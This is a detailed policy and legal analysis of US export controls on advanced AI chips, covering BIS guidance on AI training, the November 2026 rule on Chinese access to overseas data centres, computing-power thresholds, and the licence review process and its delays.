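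Published information gives less protection here than elsewhere in the EAR. Section 744.6 excludes published information and fundamental research from its limits on helping advanced Chinese chip factories, but not from its limits on supporting weapons and military intelligence. An American who teaches a Chinese military-intelligence unit to apply techniques from public papers is still performing a service for it. Natural persons employed by American and many allied companies are exempt from the chip-factory limits but not from the weapons and military-intelligence limits.

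The rule is limited mainly by the EAR's narrow definition of a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces or national guard. This excludes ordinary army units, arms manufacturers that do not make missiles, and civilian spy agencies. After Congress gave BIS the authority, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed extending the rule to military end users, military production and intelligence end users more broadly. As of August 2026, section 744.6 contained none of these additions.

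### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS explained how these rules apply to AI training on 13 May 2025, in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement describes three situations that may require a licence:

- A seller supplies advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train models for parties headquartered in China or another D:5 country.
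- A company that already has such chips puts them to that use, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer.
- A US person provides support or performs a service that may assist such training.

The three descriptions are better read as requiring a licence only when there is also "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS stated that condition when it introduced the list, although each description mentions only knowledge that the training is for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Without the condition, almost any American help with Chinese AI training would require a licence. The underlying regulations have no general ban on training models for Chinese companies, and a policy statement cannot create one. Crowell & Moring also read the statement as an application of existing prohibitions.

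Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The statement warns companies not to "self-blind". Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* takes the phrase "for or on behalf of" to include indirect arrangements, so putting a reseller between the American supplier and the Chinese customer would not remove the problem.

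The statement is guidance, not a regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out, but with it BIS began to expect companies to find out more about their customers. BIS also said it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese parties, even if the companies broke no rule. For a data centre in Malaysia that depends on American chips, the risk of being listed may matter more than the risk of a fine.

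Later rules have not changed the part on US persons. BIS last amended section 744.6 in January 2025, before the statement, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 changes lists no amendments to that section. The November rule did make much of the guidance on chips out of date, because its licence requirement applies above a set amount of computing power whether or not the supplier knows of any military purpose. Below that amount, the 2025 guidance still describes when a supplier should worry about weapons and military intelligence.

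### Three cases at the boundary

Suppose a US citizen working as an engineer in Shanghai adjusts learning rates and fixes crashes in a training run for a Chinese company that is building a shopping assistant. Section 744.6 does not require a licence for this service, because the engineer knows of no weapons or military-intelligence use. General skill in machine learning is not controlled technology either. The engineer would, however, need a licence to bring along a former employer's confidential chip designs.

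The work needs a licence once the engineer learns that the customer is a military-intelligence unit, or sees strong signs of it and decides not to ask. BIS reviews applications for such licences with a presumption of denial. The EAR also prohibit a party from going ahead with a transaction when it knows that a violation has occurred, so an engineer who knows that the servers were smuggled takes a legal risk by servicing them, even if the work is only for a shopping assistant.

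**A Chinese company downloads a published American model.** Weights that anyone can obtain and pass on count as published, so the developer needs no licence, even if a Chinese military laboratory is among thousands of users. If the developer releases the weights only to applicants it approves, they are less certain to count as published, because the EAR requires that the public can get the material without restrictions on passing it on.

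The developer's staff could still violate section 744.6 by doing more than publishing the model. If they knowingly contract with a military-intelligence unit to install and adapt it, they are providing support, even though the model is freely available to anyone.

**Ordinary access from China to an American model, through a chatbot or programming interface, needs no export licence in most cases.** The user's prompt goes to a server in the United States, and the model's weights stay there. BIS has historically taken the view that no export occurs when foreign users run software on a US server, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This applies only if the users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The paper concludes that the November rule narrows this position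 without entirely overturning it. Many American developers still refuse access from China as company policy.

Two uncertainties remain. First, a model's answer could contain controlled technology, such as unpublished know-how for producing an advanced chip, and sending that answer to China would look much like emailing the technology there. Second, some interfaces let customers train a private version of the model on their own data. The provider is then a US person helping to train a model for a Chinese company, so the May 2025 guidance becomes relevant if the provider has reason to suspect a military-intelligence customer. In that guidance, BIS defined training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while an optimisation algorithm improves it. Fine-tuning on a large dataset fits that definition. Answering prompts does not, but a contract to do so for a known military-intelligence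 unit would still be a service under section 744.6.

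## Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres outside China

A Chinese company can get AI computing power abroad by having a subsidiary buy chips or by renting time on chips that someone else owns. The United States has required licences for such purchases since November 2023. It hardly regulated renting until November 2026, when BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR.

### Buying chips through a subsidiary

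Under BIS's 2022 controls, whether a chip needed a licence depended on where it was going. A Chinese cloud company needed a licence to have Nvidia's leading chips delivered to Shanghai, but its subsidiary in Singapore could order the same chips without one. In 2023 BIS added the headquarters test, which extended the licence requirement to overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.

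The test is based on the ultimate parent, so a Luxembourg holding company between a Singapore subsidiary and its owner in Beijing makes no difference. A Chinese minority stake in a foreign company does not meet the test by itself, because the ultimate parent is elsewhere. Under the November 2026 rule, however, sellers still have to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, including minority stakes.

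The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips created doubt about the test, because the location of a buyer's parent hardly matters if every foreign sale needs a licence. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, which Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described as a rescission, but BIS left the text in the EAR for another eighteen months. Sellers therefore had to work out for themselves which of the earlier requirements applied. Morrison Foerster describe a "lack of clarity" over this period.

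According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the headquarters requirement had stayed in force throughout. On that view, a supplier that sold H200s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in December 2025 without a licence broke the law. The supplier could argue that guidance only interprets a regulation, and that the regulation's published text gave no clear notice. The November 2026 rule removes most of the doubt for later sales, because it deletes the worldwide requirement and lists the headquarters requirement among the controls already in force.

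### Renting before November 2026

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the regulations. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The conclusion fits a system built around items, because the customer sends data and receives results while the chips stay where they are.

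A Malaysian data centre could rent a company in Shenzhen the use of chips that it could not have shipped there. The headquarters test did not prevent this, because the company receiving the chips was Malaysian. Chinese firms on the Entity List also rented chips. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, got access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and third-party rentals, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. The main limits on such rentals concerned weapons and military intelligence, and they depended on what the supplier knew.

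### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 controls the supply of the chips, and BIS did not redefine renting as an export. A party needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips in-country if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to a significant volume of computing power. The same rule applies to access by companies with a Chinese ultimate parent and by companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries. The control covers the processors in 3A090, the servers in 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology, but not HBM sold on its own. The 2009 position still applies to smaller rentals.

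The supplier's knowledge is judged at the time of the transaction, and a Taiwanese server maker, for example, can't protect itself by not asking who will use the machines. Access can also be indirect, as when a Singapore reseller rents the capacity and passes it on to a firm in Hangzhou. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers.

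A supplier that checks properly and finds no sign of Chinese tenants may ship without a licence under this section. If the operator later takes on a large Chinese tenant, the operator must get a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Suppose a company in France lawfully bought 2,000 H200s in 2025 to serve European customers, and in 2027 it wants to rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer. It would need a US licence even though the servers would not move. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

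The usual 25 percent *de minimis* allowance for US content in foreign-made goods does not apply either. Under section 744.24, a US-origin chip stays covered after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign product or mixed it with foreign equipment. Otherwise, a seller might have brought the chips' share of the price within the allowance by bundling them with enough storage, cooling and cabling.

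BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, a milder policy than the one for purchases. The January 2026 rule left a presumption of denial in place for H200-class chips going to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 H200s in Frankfurt than of buying them there. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator keeps control of the chips and can cut off a tenant, while a subsidiary answers to its parent.

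### The threshold in chips

BIS sets the "significant" volume at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing that figure by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips a Chinese customer can use before the control applies. For the H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

For the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the result is about 333. The table rounds this up to the smallest whole number of chips that exceeds the threshold.

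| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 577 | 73 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 | 42 |

A cluster of 757 H200s, just below the limit, is small for training. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

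The same cluster of 757 H200s could serve about 78,000 people at once, or about 104 per chip, at the speed SemiAnalysis measured with Meta's 70-billion-weight model. BIS wrote the rule to limit both training and running advanced models, but at this level it restricts training far more.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much computation it does in total. Renting 10,000 H200s for a day exceeds the threshold, but renting 757 for a year does not, even though it delivers nearly 28 times as much computation.

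### Adding up data centres and customers

If an operator's sites are "linked data centers", the chips a customer uses at all of them count together towards the limit. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 400 H200s to a Chinese company in Frankfurt and another 400 in Paris is below the limit at each site, but if the sites are linked, the combined total of about 12.7 million exceeds it.

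Large cloud companies commonly connect their sites in roughly this way, so a whole international network could count as one data centre under a broad reading of the definition. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. They also list the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main issues for companies to raise in comments to BIS.

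It is also unclear whether an operator must add up the chips used by all its Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau and in another to "companies" headquartered there. If eight unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H200s from the same data centre, none would come near the limit alone but together they would exceed it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

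There appears to be a gap in the opposite case, where one Chinese company rents chips from several unconnected operators. It could rent 700 H200s from each of five operators, for a total of about 55 million TPP. The definition of linked data centres concerns connections between facilities, and it does not obviously cover a customer that rents from several of them. The company could easily divide the work of answering users' prompts among five sites, because each machine handles its own requests. A single training run is much harder to divide, because the servers have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. The gap therefore matters less for training, where a threshold based on processing power has most of its effect.

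Despite these problems, a fixed number has a practical advantage over a vaguer standard such as "advanced AI development", because an operator can calculate it from the rental contract without inspecting what the customer runs.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators can rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems only if they know what a customer runs. The exemption avoids restricting the ordinary foreign business of Chinese online shops and social media companies, some of which need many GPUs to serve users outside China.

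Some of these companies also develop leading AI models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and trains its own language models. The same GPUs can do both jobs, and the two kinds of software are getting harder to distinguish as companies build language models into their recommenders. An exemption for a type of use could therefore cover a large cluster that a company can quickly switch to other work.

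Moving exempt chips to model training is a change of use, so the operator would need a licence for it. That answers the legal part of the objection, but the change could still be hard to detect, because cloud operators usually promise customers not to look at their data or programs. An operator could notice some signs without looking, such as thousands of GPUs running at full capacity for weeks on one job, whereas traffic from shoppers rises and falls through the day. These signs would not be conclusive, because recommender systems also need training.

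### Services that already existed

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS requires them to "obtain" the licence in that time, so read literally, a pending application is not enough. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so operators have to apply under terms that it may still revise. Goods already on their way when the rule came out have a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions.

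Under the rule, an operator that carries on without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual, since breaking the EAR normally leads to a penalty for the violation. BIS may have chosen it because the control's design makes it hard to identify a transaction that needs a licence when a data centre received its chips years ago and still serves the same tenant. Nobody is exporting anything in that case, and the use has not changed. BIS can still refuse the operator its next chips, which is a serious threat to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years.

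The BIS rule has also started a dispute about whether earlier data centre projects needed licences. According to Morrison Foerster, it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past projects that gave remote access to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. A lot of money is at stake, because a supplier that needed a licence in 2024 and had none could face penalties now. Suppliers can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Wiley's lawyers interpret US controls before November 2026 as not prohibiting such access. Suppliers can also point out that BIS describes the rule as "establishing new rules" and gives existing services time to comply, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that those services had needed a licence all along.

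BIS has a better case where the arrangement was not an ordinary rental, and that case does not depend on how one reads the cloud opinions. The headquarters test applied from November 2023 if a foreign data centre was a front for a Chinese parent. The older end-use controls applied if the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

### Five countries with a licence requirement for nearly everyone

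The November 2026 rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers chips there more likely than normal to be diverted to someone other than the declared user. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the licence requirements for EAR country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced.

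Unlike section 744.24, this requirement applies whether or not a Chinese customer is involved, and it has no threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. For example, a supplier needs a licence to provide a Malaysian bank with one server containing eight H200s for the bank's own fraud detection.

The main exclusion covers buyers that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Under this provision, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, provided the supplier makes certain reports, while a Japanese or Singaporean competitor there needs a licence for the same servers. The rule gives American cloud companies an advantage in a fast-growing market, whether or not it reduces smuggling. BIS can argue that American companies are easier to supervise and have more to lose in the United States.

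The exclusion does not apply to section 744.24. If the American company's data centre in Johor rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese developer, a licence is needed because of the tenant.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. Singapore is a distribution centre, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, but this doesn't show that their governments tolerate smuggling. The objection is fair but limited, because agencies often have intelligence or open investigations that they can't publish, and a licence requirement is milder than a ban. Still, without stated criteria, the five governments can't tell what they would have to do to get off the list.

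### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover sales of chips to data centres in the United States, because it applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS describes the rule as covering "overseas data centers". A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 H200s in a Virginia data centre without anyone needing a licence under the section, although the limits on support for weapons and military intelligence still apply.

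There are reasons to treat American sites more leniently: US officials can inspect them, courts can order operators to hand over records, and the chips are harder to divert to China. But BIS's stated concern in the rule is what a Chinese developer could do with the computing power, and a model's capability doesn't depend on whether it was trained in Virginia or Johor.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and the Senate version is S. 3519. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the EAR. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes its passage partly to a gap that many people see in BIS's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology understands the bill as covering some foreign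 access to computing power hosted in the United States, and expects it to require more checks on customers' identities.

The bill would give BIS the power to require licences but would not itself require anyone to obtain one. Since the House vote, BIS has shown that it can restrict large overseas rentals under existing law by controlling the chips. The bill would also let it cover data centres in the United States and regulate existing rentals directly, instead of threatening the operator's future chip supplies. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users and to keep records of individual transactions.

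### Enforcement and first reactions

Enforcement of section 744.24 will depend heavily on operators outside the United States. Customs officers can inspect shipments of chips, but the evidence of a rental is in contracts, payment records and login data on foreign servers. A Chinese developer can also rent through a newly formed company in a third country, and the operator then has to find out who controls that company. In light of the investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of export violations, Bureaucracy Times asks how much of the diversion problem more licensing can solve, compared with better enforcement of the rules that already existed.

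BIS puts pressure on companies and governments that it cannot police itself. Operators need a continuing supply of American chips, so they have a strong reason to comply even where an inspection is unlikely. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible responses, including import restrictions, further licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. These threats are credible against a small operator in Malaysia but less so against the Malaysian or Brazilian government, because Washington has many other interests at stake in its relations with them.

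Malaysia did not contest the rule at first. It said data centres must comply with the US requirements, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector's growth.

Some of the comment in Washington was about the Treasury Department and the National Security Council writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This could matter in practice because BIS's staff will have to explain the linked-data-centre definition to companies and apply it to licence applications.

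## The path of a licence application through government

Suppose a server maker in California wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight H200s, to an online retailer in Hangzhou. The servers fall under 4A090 and no licence exception applies, so the company has to apply to BIS for a licence. Under the rules, it should have an answer within 90 days unless the case goes to the President. In 2025 and 2026, many companies selling to China reported much longer waits.

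### Classification and filing

BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, gives the agency 14 calendar days to answer a seller's request to classify an item and 30 days to give an advisory opinion on a broader question about the rules.

The seller files the application through SNAP-R (Simplified Network Application Process Redesign), BIS's online system. The file has to describe:

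- the items, with their ECCN, quantity and value
- the parties: the purchaser, any intermediate consignee that handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee that receives them, and the end user
- the end use, such as running product recommendations on the retailer's own website

The seller also attaches supporting documents, such as technical specifications and letters explaining the transaction. Applications for H200-class chips need special certifications as well. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* describes priority processing, which applicants request in the form's "Additional Information" block, as a route for urgent exports that protect national security, life or property. It would not help with the retailer's servers.

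An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. If the retailer later wants to pass 20 servers to a sister company that the licence does not name, someone has to ask BIS for approval again. A false or misleading statement in the file voids the licence from the day BIS issued it.

The 90 days start when BIS registers the application by entering it into its processing system. BIS can send back a defective application without registering it, in which case the 90 days do not start.

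### Review by Defense, State and Energy

Most of the deadlines come from Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), and part 750 repeats them. Within nine days of registration, BIS checks the classification and asks for anything missing. It then returns the application if the sale needs no licence, decides the case itself, or refers it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, but each can tell BIS which types it does not need to see.

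Defense concentrates on items that BIS controls for national security and regional stability, and regional stability is a main basis for the AI chip controls. State covers both grounds and foreign policy more widely, and Energy mainly covers nuclear proliferation. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who from 2015 to 2021 chaired the committee that settles disputes between the departments, describes how they approach applications. Defense looks at whether the export would strengthen the other country's armed forces, and State looks at relations with that country. Commerce can point out that a foreign competitor sells an equivalent product, in which case the American seller would lose an order if the licence were refused, but the buyer could still get what it needs.

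A reviewing department has 10 days to tell BIS what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation that support them. A department that misses the 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

No such default applies to BIS, so an application is not automatically approved if BIS fails to decide within 90 days. Clinton's order also creates no right to judicial review, so the server maker could not use it to force a decision in court.

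The review period is paused while the applicant answers questions, while officials wait for a foreign government's assurance about the end use, and while US officials verify the buyer's identity and reliability in a "pre-licence check". BIS completed 54 such checks in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, or about one for every 560 applications it processed in calendar 2025. If the buyer or its government prevents a check, officials take that into account.

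### How disagreements move up

If the departments disagree about the servers, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Only a department can escalate it from there. The applicant may present information in person at an open session of the committee, but the departments' discussions are secret, and the applicant learns the result but not the details behind it.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
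|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 days |
| Review | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, alone | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of department heads | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | No limit |

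These periods add up to exactly 90 days, so an application can take the full time at every stage and still meet the limit. BIS's web page, *Operating Committee (OC)*, is looser than the regulation because it states that the chair decides within 14 days "on average".

The Operating Committee's chair is a Commerce civil servant who is supposed to act as a neutral judge, applying existing rules to the facts. The departments advise the chair but vote only in cases involving commercial communications satellites, certain jet-engine technology, and technologies the government has identified as "emerging" or "foundational" under ECRA.

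An assistant secretary of commerce chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are political appointees. The committee had five voting members in 1995, but one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, has since become part of the State Department. The remaining four, Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, can tie, and Kim explains that the Operating Committee chair's decision then stands. If that chair has approved the servers and Commerce agrees, Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to reverse the approval.

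The Commerce Secretary chairs the Review Board, where the secretaries of the same four departments vote. The 1995 order also makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Director of Central Intelligence non-voting members. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign a department's appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the head of the department must sign any further appeal.

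Kim wrote in 2021 that only about 1 percent of applications reached the Operating Committee, and that 5 to 10 percent of those went on to the Advisory Committee. At the 2025 volume of about 30,500 applications, those rates would mean roughly 300 cases a year at the Operating Committee and 15 to 30 at the Advisory Committee. AI and chip applications are probably overrepresented among these cases, because the committees' caseload grew sharply after BIS imposed new requirements on Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in 2019 and 2020 without saying clearly what officials should approve.

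Some members of Congress have wanted to let a single department's view prevail because they believe Commerce routinely ignores Defense. Kim rejects this and reports that the vast majority of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations. Kim ran the process for six years, so he knows it well but also has a stake in how it is judged. His account is hard for outsiders to check because the discussions are secret.

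### What the applicant can receive

If BIS approves the sale, the licence normally lasts four years and sets a quantity and a dollar value. The server maker could charge up to 10 percent more than the stated total, but it could not ship more than the 100 servers licensed. BIS often attaches conditions, such as requiring the buyer to file reports or forbidding it to pass the goods on. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and it can order back goods that are already on their way.

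BIS may also return an application without approving or denying it if the file has a serious defect that officials could not get corrected. The company can resubmit, but BIS treats the new file as a new application, and the 90 days start again. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in Transport Topics in April 2026. The logistics site JCtrans puts denials that year at 2 percent. If both figures are right, about 13 percent ended some other way, presumably most of them as returns.

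A denial takes longer. BIS sends a notice of intent to deny within five days of its decision. The notice includes the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says it has changed its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, decides the appeal.

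### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also require a licence where no published rule does, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that imposes the requirement for particular items, customers or uses. The name comes from part 744 of the EAR, under which some licence requirements begin when BIS informs a party of them. The letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor without one can go on selling.

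BIS has used such letters for some of its most important AI controls. It imposed the 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip by letter, so it lists the restriction among its achievements for the year but includes no rule on the chip in its list of that year's regulatory changes. In April 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to American makers of chipmaking tools to stop sales to plants of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026).

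A letter can affect more people than it covers. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered access by foreign persons, but S&P Global (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably separate them from American users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, told a House hearing that July that for these letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments therefore review licence applications but need not approve the letter that makes a licence necessary. A letter lets BIS act within days and without publishing intelligence about a buyer, but other companies can't see the rule or tell whether it will soon apply to them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the hearing that private letters were replacing rules that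 apply equally to everyone. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 38 percent of respondents to a July 2026 survey for the US-China Business Council, a trade group, named the increased use of tools such as these letters as a major challenge.

### Processing times in 2025 and 2026

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 days in 2025. In a letter to Kessler and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 29 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rise from 38 to 62 "a stark increase" but did not mention the 2024 figure. BIS compares 2025 with 2024 and finds almost no change. Both comparisons are accurate, but 22 days of the 24-day increase had occurred by 2024, under the previous administration.

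BIS also processed fewer applications, about 30,500 in 2025. That is about 20 percent below both fiscal 2023 and, by Warren's calculation, the average for 2019 to 2023. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the number fell because companies filed 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024 and the government shut down for 43 days. Other sources told Bloomberg that the number processed fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025. If both percentages are right, BIS processed about 12 percent fewer applications than it would have if processing had fallen only as much as filings. The shutdown lasted about 12 percent of the year, so the two reasons could account for the whole drop only if licensing stopped completely during the shutdown, but BIS writes that the shutdown "slowed" reviews.

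They also leave out the pauses earlier in the year. BIS put applications on hold in February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). Bloomberg reporters saw photographs of a licensing officer's instructions showing that a suspension was in effect in March. Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025) reported that BIS had stopped and restarted processing several times by August. Nvidia's H20 applications were among those waiting that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export...*, which cites Reuters.

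An average for processed applications also says little about a backlog, because an application that has waited since 2024 does not enter the figure until BIS finishes with it. Surveys of exporters give a much worse picture than the official average:

- CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a think tank's survey of 31 technology exporters between January and March 2026, found that 56 percent had average waits of more than 180 days. Only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for companies with China as a main market and 135 for the others.
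- Zheng's survey, also of 31 companies, found that 66 percent had applications pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years. A majority (56 percent) said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

Neither sample represents all exporters. CSIS distributed its questionnaire through three industry associations, about two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor companies, and firms with complaints had more reason to answer. The comparison between China and other markets is based on 20 and 7 companies respectively. Still, the results are compatible with BIS's average if ordinary applications move quickly and a minority, many of them for chips and for China, barely progress. Several companies told CSIS that their China applications seemed to be waiting at the final approval stage for guidance from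 BIS's leadership. If so, the delay comes after the other departments' review, when the 30-day default does not protect the applicant.

The official average for 2025 and Zheng's July survey are the latest broad measures of waiting times. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) described BIS as still emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### Staff losses and review by senior officials

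BIS lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, between 2024 and early 2026, according to Transport Topics. Its licensing and rulemaking unit, Export Administration, lost nearly a fifth of the 218 people listed in a March 2024 budget document. Those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Licensing officers need technical experience to judge whether a stated use fits the hardware, for example whether a retailer plausibly needs 800 H200s.

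New money has gone mainly to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to raise the number of enforcement posts from 299 to 669 in fiscal 2027. Export Administration would get 38 more posts, for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement with technical assessments and licensing determinations. These posts might help with applications, but Kessler did not present them as a way to shorten the queue.

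Several of the more than 20 people who spoke to Bloomberg about BIS attributed delays to its leadership. They said that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, has a computer system for doing so, and tells companies to call him if they complain. Earlier under secretaries rarely got involved in individual cases. Bloomberg's sources also said that Lutnick often demands the final word. If the account of Kessler's role is right, his involvement weakens the appeal procedure, because a company refused a licence after his review would have to appeal to him.

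The person familiar with BIS's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role. The person agreed that the administration has exercised more control over the agency's work but denied that this caused a backlog. The person also described many of those who left as disgruntled employees unwilling to change how they worked.

BIS says closer scrutiny has ended "rubber-stamping". Its main evidence is that the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted 16 between April and December 2025. The difference is large, but the first figure covers four years and the second nine months. Both concern the riskiest buyers, so they do not explain why an application for a routine sale should take a year. The 85 percent approval rate in 2023 is also weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since companies tend not to apply when they expect a refusal.

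In April 2026 Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* in the House. It would direct BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo an audit of its review process, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog in Export License Reviews*. BIS already has a 90-day limit, so the reports and the audit would probably have more effect than the deadline.

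### Disputes over sales to China

The leadership that companies blame for stalled applications has also approved very large sales. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). CSIS was collecting complaints about held China applications during the same six months. Political priority therefore seems to affect how quickly a China application is decided at least as much as its place in the queue.

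People familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that negotiations over tariffs and trade deals had led to reversed decisions and unclear instructions for staff. The White House presents its involvement as deliberate, and its spokesman told Bloomberg that BIS was taking a "hands-on approach" to carrying out the President's agenda.

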